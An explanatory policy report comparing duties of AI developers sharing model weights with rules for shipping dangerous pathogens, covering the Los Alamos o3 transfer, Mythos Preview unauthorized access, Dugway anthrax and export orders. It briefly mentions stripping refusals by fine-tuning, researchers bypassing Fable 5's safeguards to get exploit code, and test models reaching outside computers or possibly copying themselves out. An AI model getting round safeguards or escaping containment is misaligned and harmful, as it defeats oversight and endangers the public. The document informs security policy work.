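# Duties of those who share AI model weights or dangerous pathogens with other laboratories

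## What is shared, with whom, and which duties are in question

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers often share copies of their models with other organisations, such as the cloud company that runs a model for them, a government laboratory or a customer. Infectious disease laboratories have been sending each other dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins for far longer. In this report, the provider is the party that hands something over, and the recipient is the party that receives it. After the handover, the recipient chooses the staff, locks and passwords, and if those are bad, the provider's own precautions offer little protection.

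How much does the provider still owe everyone else at that point? Governments have written detailed rules on this for pathogens. The rules for AI models are newer and less detailed, and much depends on private contracts.

### Model weights

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts repeatedly until the model's output is useful. The US research organisation RAND (2024) focused *Securing AI Model Weights* on them because it reasoned that they contain the results of everything expensive about a model: the data, the algorithmic improvements, and the computing, which reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4. To use the model, someone who has the weights needs only its architecture, which is the structure that the numbers fill, and computers to run it on. An attacker might be able to infer the architecture from the weights, and RAND estimated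 the cost of running the model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

Weights, unlike know-how, are also a single object. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later study of the ideas behind the models, notes that an insight can leave a company in one brief conversation. Weights are a file of several terabytes, which can't be passed on that way. A developer can count the copies, lock them up and ship them, much as a laboratory does with vials.

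The weights file also contains some of the model's safeguards, and whoever holds the file can remove them. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda on protecting AI systems, points out that when a chatbot declines a dangerous request, the refusal often comes from the weights themselves. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence guided by more than 100 experts, describes how people remove such refusals, for example by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on examples they choose. Other safeguards, such as filters on requests and staff who watch for abuse, operate on the developer's side and are not transferred with the file.

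Nobody can reliably recall shared model weights. Bengio and colleagues note that after a public release, sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which deters casual users, but everyone who has already downloaded it still has it, and the developer cannot make them install a corrected version. A private transfer to one recipient is less final, because the provider can ask the recipient to delete the file and an honest recipient will comply. But the provider cannot tell from outside whether the recipient made another copy first.

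### Custody, access and the kinds of recipient

People often use "sharing a model" to mean either custody, which is holding a copy of the weights, or access, which is being able to use the model without holding them, usually over a network. Bengio and colleagues set out a scale of release options that runs from models no outsider can use, through chat applications and programming interfaces, to weights that anyone may download. Allowing downloads is a large step on that scale because it gives outsiders custody. A customer who fine-tunes a model through the developer's interface can change its behaviour considerably but never holds the weights, so the developer can monitor the use, fix a fault for everybody at once, or close the account. The developer can do none of these things once a recipient has custody, unless the recipient helps or some technical device was built in beforehand.

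Cloud hosts have custody of weights almost by definition, since a model runs where its weights are. OpenAI, for instance, has described Microsoft as its preferred partner for computing infrastructure. A host may have no right or wish to look at the weights, but their safety depends on its security. Bengio and colleagues mention an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems among the reported security breaches at leading AI companies. That breach was not a theft of weights, but it does show that a developer cannot protect its weights just by securing its own offices.

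Government laboratories are the second kind of recipient, and one transfer to them is unusually well documented. On 30 January 2025 OpenAI announced, in *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, that it would work with Microsoft to deploy one of its o-series reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three main US nuclear weapons laboratories, were to share it. On the same day, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) used the word "install" instead of "deploy", and added that Venado would move to a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that OpenAI's o3 model was running there by 28 August.

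In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases that held the weights of o3, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, by the journalist Joshua Keating, who visited in January 2026. Neither party's announcement mentions weights. The delivery was a physical transfer of custody and closely resembled the delivery of a dangerous sample.

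The laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet. This helps security, and Los Alamos very probably guards its secrets better than OpenAI does, but it also means that OpenAI cannot monitor the model over a network as it monitors its ordinary customers. OpenAI instead promised "careful and selective review of use cases" for the nuclear security work, along with advice from its researchers with security clearances. The announcements do not specify whether a reviewer can stop a use, who inspects the machine's security, or what eventually happens to the copy. The last question could arise soon, because Venado dates from 2024 and supercomputers at Los Alamos now last three to five years, according to Vox.

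Customers who run a model on their own machines also have custody, and the provider may not know who they are. In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, in two sizes, for anyone to download. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reported that it was the company's first open-weight release since GPT-2. OpenAI had no particular recipient to vet, so it tested the model by fine-tuning versions of it for harmful purposes. Bengio and colleagues relate that, according to OpenAI, these versions did not reach its thresholds for high capability. They add that testers still find it hard to measure how well such safeguards would hold against a real attack. When anyone can download a model, this kind of test is the only check before transfer, and the developer has only one chance to do it.

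### The Mythos Preview case

Outside evaluators, the companies and institutes that test a developer's model, can often do their work with access alone. But unauthorized people can also gain access, as happened in April 2026. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered capable of enabling dangerous cyberattacks, and had limited it to a small number of companies for testing. Bloomberg reported on 21 April, in *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users*, that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. The forum was a Discord channel whose members collect information on unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web.

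According to SiliconANGLE (2026), one member of the group worked for a recipient, a contractor that does evaluation work for Anthropic, and the group reportedly used that person's credentials to gain access. Bloomberg's source said that the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes, and supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration.

Nothing in these accounts indicates that any weights left Anthropic. They describe outsiders using the model, which takes a working login, not copying it. Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no indication of activity beyond the vendor or of any effect on its own systems. A company's statement in the first days of its own inquiry is weak evidence that something did not happen, but this one fits everything else that the reporters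 found. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay written in the following months, calls the episode a breach of Anthropic's systems, which goes further than Anthropic's own account. On the evidence so far, Anthropic lost control over access to the model, and could end that access by cancelling credentials. If the contractor had held the weights and the group had copied them, cancelling credentials would not have stopped the group from using the model.

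### Two scales of precaution

Here, security means protection against theft or unauthorised use by people. Containment means keeping a pathogen, or an AI model that can act, inside the place where people study it. Security and containment each have their own scale. The Mythos Preview case was a failure of security. The test failures of 2026 were failures of containment, because models being tested reached computers outside the test environment.

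Biosafety levels grade containment from BSL-1 to BSL-4, the strictest. The US manual that most laboratories follow, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, assigns BSL-1 to work with organisms that do not normally make healthy adults ill, and BSL-2 to work with those that cause disease of moderate severity. BSL-3 is for agents that can cause serious or fatal disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and calls for controlled entry and inward airflow. BSL-4 is for agents such as Ebola virus, which staff handle inside sealed cabinets or while wearing full suits with their own air supply.

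RAND grades the protection of model weights from SL1 to SL5, according to the strongest attacker a system should withstand. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders. SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading state-level hacking institutions, and SL5 most top-priority operations by the very best of them. The scheme is based on interviews with 32 experts and, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a list of 38 distinct ways to attack. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3, though this is one author's judgement, not an audit.

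Biosafety levels and RAND's security levels cannot be converted into each other, because the first are based on the harm an organism could do if it escaped and the second on who might try to break in. RAND also wrote its scale for AI developers to apply to themselves, so a provider that asks a host for SL3 is applying a standard meant for the provider's own premises to another organization.

### How far weights resemble pathogens

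A small quantity of either is enough, because the holder can make more. Growing a virus takes cells, equipment and practised hands, however, and the stock may change as it grows. Copying a file takes minutes or hours and the copy is exact. The comparison tips the other way after an escape. A pathogen can spread from person to person without anybody's help, while a weights file lies where it is until somebody loads it onto suitable hardware. (A model that can operate computers might one day copy itself out, a possibility that *Closing the AI Security Gap* takes seriously.)

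The loss of weights is harder to notice than the loss of a pathogen. A missing vial leaves a gap in the freezer, though a thief who takes a drop and puts the vial back leaves none, and an accidental infection may go unnoticed until a technician falls ill. Stolen weights never leave a gap, since the original stays in place. RAND points out that terabytes leaving a building are easier to spot than a short document. Their size helps with detection on a network the provider monitors, but much less on the recipient's network, and not at all if someone carries the drives out of the building.

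The most quoted finding about weight theft is that, as of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed and publicly documented case. The finding covers only theft, so it is consistent with RAND's count of at least one leading model, arguably two, that had already leaked irreversibly by 2024. It also covers only confirmed cases, and a victim may never know that a theft occurred. Later lapses do not clearly change the finding. Besides the Mythos Preview access, *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists two at Anthropic in March 2026, neither of them a theft of weights: a misconfigured publishing system that revealed the model's existence early, and the accidental exposure of source code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

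Neither weights nor pathogens can be reliably recalled once shared. A laboratory can sterilise its pathogen stocks in front of a witness, but a dishonest one can keep a tube back. An outbreak can still burn out or be ended with quarantine and vaccines, whereas downloaded weights do not disappear on their own.

The biggest difference is in who is at risk. A leak from a pathogen laboratory endangers its own staff first, then their families and neighbours, so its director has a strong personal reason to fix it. A host that is careless with weights doesn't endanger anyone in its building. If the weights are stolen, the host loses a customer and some reputation, while the developer loses an asset that cost hundreds of millions of dollars and strangers may suffer from whatever the thief does with the model. If providers of pathogens need rules to make them check their recipients, the case for such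 rules is, on this point at least, stronger for weights, because recipients have less to fear from their own carelessness.

### Check, stay informed, report

Before a transfer, the provider may have a duty to check who the recipient is and whether it can keep the weights or pathogen safe. After the transfer, the provider may have a duty to stay informed by inspection, by technical monitoring or by requiring the recipient to tell it about problems. If the provider learns of a danger at the recipient's site, it may have a duty to report the danger to the recipient's management, to an authority or to the people at risk.

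Reporting depends heavily on the difference between a hazard and an incident. A hazard is an unsafe condition that has not yet caused a loss, leak or injury, and an incident is an event in which one has occurred. Credentials at Anthropic's contractor were a hazard because strangers could use them, and the incident began when strangers did. Anthropic said it was investigating "a report", which suggests that it learned of the incident from journalists some time after the first use.

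The same problem is harder at Los Alamos. A weakness in a classified machine could last for years, and OpenAI would have no way to see it from California. One of OpenAI's cleared researchers might notice it but could not freely describe it to colleagues without clearance, so the company might be unable to act on a flaw that one of its own employees knew about.

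## What a sender of dangerous pathogens must check before shipping

In the United States, a laboratory may not send plague bacteria to another laboratory until the government has approved that particular shipment. The bacteria are a select agent, one of the pathogens and toxins on a government list that also includes Ebola virus, anthrax and ricin. The eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), part of the online edition of federal regulations, contains the list and the rules for transferring anything on it. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which enforces these rules. The Department of Agriculture's transfer rule, eCFR's *Transfers*, matches the CDC's almost word for word, so a laboratory follows the same steps whichever agency handles its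 request.

### From request to receipt

If one university wants plague bacteria from another, both need a certificate of registration that covers plague, because the eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments* prohibits anyone without a certificate or an exemption from possessing, using or transferring a select agent. The recipient then requests the bacteria on Form 2.

The Federal Select Agent Program's *Request to Transfer Select Agents and Toxins* explains the form's three sections block by block. The recipient completes Section 1, naming the scientist who will be responsible for the vial and listing the provider's details, the agents it wants and the carrier, and its Responsible Official signs. Every registered laboratory must appoint such an official and give them the authority to make it follow the rules.

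Program staff compare the request with the certificates. They may approve it if the recipient's certificate includes the agent and the recipient meets all the other requirements. The provider must have a certificate too, unless it is exempt or is sending the agent from abroad. According to a 2012 APHIS/CDC procedure, the usual wait was 48 hours for a form without discrepancies. Staff can answer that quickly because they did most of the work of assessing the recipient's laboratory when they registered it.

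The approval lasts 30 calendar days, but it becomes void at once if any fact it was based on changes, such as the contents of either laboratory's certificate. It covers only one shipment. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ*, a provider that ships on two different days needs two approvals, though several boxes that leave on the same day can share one.

The provider now completes Section 2, listing the strain (if known), the number of containers, their total volume, the person who packed them and the person expecting them at the other end. A copy goes in the box. The packer must be someone the government has individually approved to handle select agents. The label outside must say that the box holds an infectious substance, but it need not identify a select agent, and the Program considers such a box "lost in the crowd" of other parcels until the right person takes it. An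 approved employee may also carry the vial by hand, much as OpenAI's representative carried the weights of o3 to Los Alamos, but the form and the approval are still necessary.

The Program considers the vial received only when an approved person has opened the package under suitable containment and checked the contents, so a signature at the loading dock does not count. The recipient then has two business days to submit Section 3, confirming what arrived and in what condition. The recipient must notify CDC or APHIS immediately if the package has not arrived within 48 hours after the expected delivery time, if it is so damaged that the agent may have escaped, or if the contents do not match the provider's list.

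Sometimes a laboratory receives a select agent it did not request. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2017) advises laboratories to have a written plan for this, to move the package into a registered area immediately, and to tell the Program within 24 hours.

### What the provider still has to judge

The provider does not inspect the recipient's laboratory at any step. The government may inspect it before issuing the certificate and may return later without warning. A registered laboratory must also have written plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and must test them in a drill at least once a year. The provider relies on the certificate as evidence of all this. It can read the recipient's sections of the form in the Program's online system, but these contain names, agents and delivery details, not the findings of the last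 inspection.

The rules are also stricter about the recipient's registration than about the sender's. A hospital that finds plague in a patient's sample can send the sample to a registered laboratory once the Program approves, even if the hospital itself is not registered. In the United States, only law enforcement may receive a select agent without being registered.

There is a good case for leaving inspection to the government. Inspectors can demand records and arrive unannounced, whereas a provider would need the recipient's consent to do either, and a popular provider would have to visit dozens of laboratories. But the provider may know things that inspectors do not. It may have worked with the recipient's scientists, or noticed that a request makes no sense for their research.

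Older versions of the form made more use of that knowledge. One set of APHIS/CDC instructions from 2008 had the provider obtain the government's approval. Another from that year told a provider who suspected that the recipient might misuse the agent to consult one of the agencies before the transfer. The current instructions have the recipient request approval, and they no longer contain that advice. A suspicious provider can still telephone the CDC or refuse to ship, because approval doesn't oblige it to go ahead with the transfer.

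Small quantities of toxin are the main exception. A scientist may hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin, for example, or 1,000 milligrams of ricin, without registering, and such amounts can be transferred without an agency's approval. Instead, the provider must use "due diligence" and record who the recipient is, how to reach them, how much toxin it sent and what legitimate need they claim. It must also report suspicious activity to the CDC, and the government can ask for its records at any time. The provider therefore has its own duty to check the recipient's identity and purpose, but the regulation does not require it to ask whether the recipient has a lock on the freezer or has trained its staff.

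### Material outside the list

Many dangerous organisms are not select agents, including the tuberculosis bacterium, which requires a BSL-3 laboratory, and the ordinary form of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19. A US laboratory can send either one to another US laboratory without Form 2. Packaging and transport laws still apply, but a contract called a material transfer agreement usually sets the terms between provider and recipient.

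The best-known model agreement is the *Uniform Biological Material Transfer Agreement* (1995), which the US National Institutes of Health published mainly to make sharing faster. Universities had been negotiating a new contract for every shipment, and arguments over patents and publication caused long delays. An institution signs the uniform agreement once, and its scientists then need only a short letter for each shipment.

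The agreement lets the recipient use the material only for teaching and academic research, and only in the named scientist's laboratory. The recipient needs the provider's written consent to pass the material to anyone else, even a colleague elsewhere in the same institution, and must refer outside requests to the provider. The rules are looser for modifications, which are new substances the recipient makes that contain the original material. The recipient can distribute these to non-profit organisations for research or teaching under a similar agreement.

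The agreement contains very little about safe handling, although the NIH explained when introducing it that material transfer agreements matter partly because they require recipients to handle materials with care. The uniform text sets no biosafety level, gives the provider no right to visit and does not require the recipient to describe its facilities. Its one general safety term requires the recipient to obey the applicable laws and regulations. The recipient does not have to tell the provider if a tube leaks or somebody falls ill, although it must tell the provider when it files certain patent applications.

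A provider that learns of bad conditions some other way can end the agreement on 30 days' written notice and then tell the recipient to return or destroy any remaining material. If the recipient asks for time to finish its research, the provider must wait up to a year, unless it is ending the agreement because of a breach or an imminent health risk. Even then the 30 days' notice applies, and the agreement provides no faster way to stop the work.

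The recipient accepts liability for any damage that arises from its use, storage or disposal of the material. The provider warns that the material "may have hazardous properties" and gives no warranty. It is liable to the recipient for losses from the recipient's use only where the law allows and its own gross negligence or wilful misconduct caused them. A contract binds only the parties to it, so these terms do not settle what an infected neighbour could claim from either laboratory. The NIH's shorter letter for materials in which nobody claims property rights has the same liability terms.

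These terms give the provider little reason to investigate a recipient. A provider that was ordinarily careless in choosing a recipient would not be liable to that recipient, and asking questions takes time that the agreement was meant to save.

Repositories, the collections that supply microbes to researchers as a regular service, ask for more. Two of the largest in the United States are ATCC, a non-profit organisation, and BEI Resources, which ATCC manages for the NIH. Before shipping a pathogen, they generally ask the customer to register, name an institution that will take responsibility, show that it has suitable facilities and a safety programme, and sign a material transfer agreement. These checks rely mostly on documents the customer supplies.

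In 1995, ATCC shipped plague bacteria to Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio microbiologist with ties to white supremacists, who had ordered them on the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist. Congress called for federal rules on such transfers the following year. Registration addresses this kind of fraud because the government has the recipient's name, address and list of agents on file before any order arrives.

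### Shipments to other countries

The Select Agent Program does not check recipients outside the United States. A provider that exports a select agent does not file Form 2. According to the Program's guidance, it needs an export licence from the Department of Commerce instead. Licensing officials mainly review where the agent is going, who will use it and for what purpose. Their review can keep plague out of a weapons programme, but they do not inspect the foreign laboratory's airflow or training.

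Article III of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention also focuses on purpose. It forbids member states to transfer biological agents or toxins to anyone for weapons purposes, or to help anyone acquire them for those purposes. It binds governments, which then have to control their own laboratories and companies. The treaty allows work for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes", so even a careless laboratory satisfies Article III if its aims are peaceful. The US toxin rule uses very similar words for the needs that a recipient may claim.

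Canada requires more of the sender. Its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act covers many more organisms than the US list, including ones that pose only a moderate risk, and requires a licence to possess, transfer, import or export them. Anyone who knowingly does so must take all reasonable precautions to protect the public. Canadian regulations also require an exporter to take reasonable care to satisfy itself that the foreign recipient will follow the biosafety and biosecurity standards that apply in the recipient's country.

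The US transfer rule has no equivalent of that last duty. Canada's duty is modest, since "reasonable care" might amount to a questionnaire and the foreign standards might be poor. But it does make the exporter ask about safety when its own government cannot inspect the recipient. An AI developer that sends weights to a host abroad is in a similar position.

### Live anthrax from Dugway

All of these checks depend on the provider knowing what is in the vial. The US Army's Dugway Proving Ground, a test site in Utah, treated anthrax spores with gamma radiation to kill them and, believing them dead, supplied them to laboratories developing defences against biological weapons. Killed spores are outside the select agent rules, so recipients needed no registration and Dugway needed no approval to ship. On 22 May 2015 a private company told the CDC that it had found live spores in one of these shipments.

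Dugway had prepared 86 lots of supposedly dead spores since 2004, according to the U.S. Army's *AR 15-6 Investigation Report* (2015). Dugway still had 33 of them, and when it retested those with a method the CDC had just developed, 17 contained small numbers of live spores.

The number of laboratories known to have received live spores kept rising. In early June, PBS's *More labs received live anthrax samples than previously thought* reported at least 51. By 9 June, the count was 68, according to PBS's *More labs got shipments of live anthrax samples* (2015). In July, Grens's *Anthrax Sent in Error to 86 Labs* gave 86, counting only those that the Army site had supplied directly. The deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, expected the figure to rise as the CDC traced secondary shipments, according to U.S. Forces Korea. The Army's final count was 194 laboratories, in all 50 states and nine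 foreign countries. *Biological Select Agents and Toxins* (2018), by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, gives the number of shipments as 575.

Much of the rise from 86 to 194 probably came from recipients passing samples on, which they had little reason not to do because everyone believed the spores were dead. Even 194 may be too low, because the Army derived it from the 17 lots that failed the new test, and 53 of the original 86 lots were no longer in Dugway's stock to be tested.

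According to Work, Dugway failed to kill all the spores, and its own tests failed to reveal this. The second error is hard to rule out completely because, as the Army's investigators pointed out, a laboratory can be certain that a batch contains no live spores only if it uses up the whole batch in testing. If ten live spores are scattered through a batch and the laboratory tests one twentieth of it, the test will miss all ten about 60% of the time. Spores may also have recovered from radiation damage after the batch passed the test, though the investigators thought this possibility needed research. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss before its release had a similar limit, since failing to find a dangerous capability does not prove that the model has none.

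But Dugway also had ordinary failings. It had issued a "death certificate" for every lot, and investigators found evidence that some staff had manipulated the certificates or filled them in carelessly. Managers had played down earlier accidents or blamed outsiders. The Army, judging its own laboratory, nevertheless concluded that no individual or institution was directly responsible, though it suggested that it consider holding twelve people accountable. The scientific uncertainty does not excuse a false certificate, though it is a fair reason not to blame one person for the shipments.

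Inspectors visited Dugway, a registered laboratory, every two or three years but did not catch the problem. They checked its written procedures and its building, but did not review how it produced its killed spores. When inspectors announced a visit, the laboratory had time to prepare. The DoD Office of Inspector General found that some of the military's select agent laboratories were inspected irregularly or not at all. These gaps weaken the case for the transfer scheme, in which a provider trusts a recipient because the government has registered and inspected it. Inspectors who missed faulty production at Dugway for a decade could also miss faulty storage at a recipient.

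No one is known to have caught anthrax from the shipments. The Army concluded that they had posed no risk to public health and credited its safeguards, but the inspector general judged that weaknesses in the military laboratories had put the public at risk. The low concentration of live spores seems to explain the lack of illness better than the safeguards do, because recipients had little reason to take full precautions with spores they believed were dead.

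### What changed, and the duty to inform

The Defense Department stopped shipping inactivated anthrax in July 2015, and the Army later extended the halt to other select agents. In August the investigators found contamination outside the sealed equipment in one of Dugway's laboratories, and within days the CDC suspended the laboratory's registration for all select agents. The halt on inactivated anthrax lasted until 2017. By March 2018, GAO found, the department had carried out 18 of the 35 recommendations that GAO reviewed, but it had no way to measure whether they worked. Dugway was still trying to regain its registration.

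In January 2017 APHIS (2017) and HHS, the health department to which the CDC belongs, also added requirements for killing select agents to their regulations. A laboratory must now have data showing that its method works, and must confirm the result with a test designed to detect survivors. The scientist in charge signs a certificate with the date and the method, and a copy must go with every transfer of the killed material. The Army's investigators had suggested exempting amounts too small to infect anyone, because nobody can prove that a batch is completely dead. The regulations still generally require the test to show that no live agent remains, though a laboratory can ask the health department to accept other evidence.

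The certificate addresses the sender's duty to tell the recipient truthfully what it is getting, which checking the recipient cannot replace. Even a competent laboratory will not use the right cabinet, vaccinate its staff or refuse the package if it believes that live anthrax spores are dead. Dugway's recipients had also relied on certificates, so a signature alone adds little. The new requirement is better because the provider must also keep the evidence behind the signature, which an inspector can ask to see.

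The uniform transfer agreement protects the recipient much less. Its general warning about hazardous properties applies equally to live and dead spores, and it disclaims any warranty, so the provider does not guarantee that the label is correct. If Dugway had sent its spores on those terms, a recipient that suffered a loss from using them would have had to show gross negligence or wilful misconduct to hold Dugway liable. The manipulated death certificates might have met that standard, but an honest mistake in testing would not have.

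A provider may also learn only after shipping, as Dugway did, that a batch contains live spores. The Federal Select Agent Program recommends that laboratories keep a record of who receives their inactivated material, but the regulations do not require one. Without a record, the provider might be unable to warn everyone who received the batch.

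## What laws require before model weights leave the developer

The European Union's AI Act covers the security of advanced models in a single line, Article 55(1)(d). It requires developers to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and for "the physical infrastructure of the model", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, a law firm's copy of the provision. The duty applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, the Act's term for the most capable models, whose failure or misuse could cause large-scale harm.

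The article does not mention weights, but the European Commission's *Recital 115*, which accompanies it, suggests "securing model weights, algorithms, servers, and data sets" and asks developers to consider leaks, unauthorised releases and theft. It also says protection should last for the model's whole life, where appropriate. A recital helps courts interpret a law but does not create duties by itself.

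The wording suggests that the duty covers a copy somebody else holds, because it protects the model and the machines the model runs on, wherever they are. If a cloud host runs the model, the host's data centre is part of the model's physical infrastructure, so the developer could hardly claim adequate protection by securing only its own offices. But Article 55 binds only the developer. It gives the developer no right to inspect a host and sets no minimum standard for hosts, so the developer has to obtain good security from the host by contract.

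A recipient that alters the model may acquire duties of its own. According to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models (reproduced on an unofficial website by Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*), whoever fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a model can become the legal provider of the modified version. A host that stores and runs the weights unchanged does not become a provider.

### The Code of Practice

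The Code is voluntary, but the Act lets developers rely on it to show that they comply with Article 55. Signatories promise in Commitment 6 to maintain enough security that the risks from unauthorised release, unauthorised access and theft are acceptable. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, notes that the security chapter covers physical security and dishonest insiders as well as hacking.

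The commitment lasts until the developer publishes the model's parameters (its weights) or securely deletes them. A developer that wipes its own servers has not really deleted the weights if a host still has a copy. This is another reason to think the commitment covers copies held elsewhere, though it does not mention hosts or other recipients.

Commitment 6 also exempts any model less capable than one anybody can download. This is sensible, since a thief gains little by stealing a model worse than a free one. A developer's duty to protect a model can therefore end when a competitor releases a better one for download. The copy of o3 at Los Alamos may already be exempt, because downloadable models have improved a great deal since 2025.

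Developers have owed the Article 55 duties since August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026 and made information requests that month. Such requests are an early step and do not mean that the Commission has found any developer's security inadequate. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, explains that the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and appoint outside experts to evaluate them.

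### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is more explicit about weights. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how they secure "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". This wording is broad enough to cover a copy on a host's machines, because a host's employee who copied the weights would be an external party making an unauthorised transfer. "Unreleased" most naturally describes the weights, so the requirement should also cover a model that customers can use over a network but cannot download.

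SB 53 leaves the content of the framework largely to the developer and does not clearly require it to promise anything about recipients. Any such promises it does make are enforceable, so a company that promises to audit every host breaks the law if it fails to do so. If the company describes only the security of its own data centres, a lapse at a host might not breach anything it promised.

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's approach closely. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it does not yet require anything of developers about to hand over weights.

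### Export control

The recipient's identity matters under export control law, but not under the EU provision or California's law. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which can require a licence depending on the item, destination country, recipient and intended use.

Technology can be exported without crossing a border. If a company in San Francisco gives controlled technology to an employee who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to the employee's home country. But a transfer between two American companies inside the United States is not an export, unless the recipient's foreign staff obtain the technology. (The regulations also mention "in-country" transfers, but the term refers to transfers within a foreign country.) A US developer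 can therefore give its weights to a careless US host without an export licence.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration tried to add weights to the list of controlled items through its AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, with exceptions for companies from close allies. It did not cover weights already published. The rule also set physical and computer security conditions for the standing permissions it offered to companies building large data centres abroad. Those conditions would have made permission under US export law depend partly on how well a recipient protected what it received, as the select agent rules do for pathogens.

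The rule did not last long enough for anyone to see whether this would work. On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, which it said had "stifled American innovation", according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) instead describes a policy of non-enforcement. An announcement does not by itself repeal a regulation, but in practice developers could export weights without the licence the rule had required.

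### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

A year later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards, including separate AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

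Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, then found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter's central sentence, which required Anthropic to apply for a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The order also covered deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, and it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

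That sentence controls "the Mythos or Fable models" and mentions neither weights nor access. The widely quoted instruction to "suspend all access" comes from Anthropic's description of the order. The order must have covered weights, because sending someone the weights is the most complete way to export a model. The evidence that it also covered access is strong. Anthropic acted on that reading, and Lutnick used the same language in the department's next letter, writing that he would "permit certain trusted partners to access the Claude Mythos 5 Model", as quoted in Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026).

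The legal case for controlling weights is much stronger than the case for controlling access. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export law because they are the technology itself. The Harvard Law Review essay agrees that giving a foreign national direct use of the weights is probably a release of technology. Even this is not certain. Mayer Brown points out that the regulations define technology as something required to develop, produce or use another item, and that the letter did not identify any such item.

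Remote access is harder to fit into the regulations because the weights typically stay on American servers, as Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* observes. Mayer Brown cites three BIS opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought BIS did not already have that power.

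The department could reply that access might amount to a slow transfer of the technology, because customers can extract some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. An expert can sometimes work back from a finished program to its source code, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreign national the finished program as a deemed export. The comparison is persuasive on the existing rules, but it does not show that the rules are wise, since a competitor that distils a model may gain much of what it would have gained by stealing the weights.

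Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that a model's individual answers could be controlled technology if they help someone develop a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. This would give BIS a reason to control dangerous answers, but it would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop those answers. The two sides disagreed about whether the filters could be trusted.

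### How the government lifted the order

On 26 June Lutnick ended the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to his letter, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Semafor reported that the annex listed more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5, the model with stronger safeguards, remained blocked.

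For four days the government thus had something like a register of approved recipients, but it covered use of a model, not custody of its weights. The criteria for approval are not public. Semafor had earlier reported one American concern, that a partner with access to Mythos, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, was too closely linked to China. Export officials normally ask who the recipient is and where the technology might end up. Whether the recipient protects its passwords, which was the weakness in the Mythos Preview case, is a quite different question.

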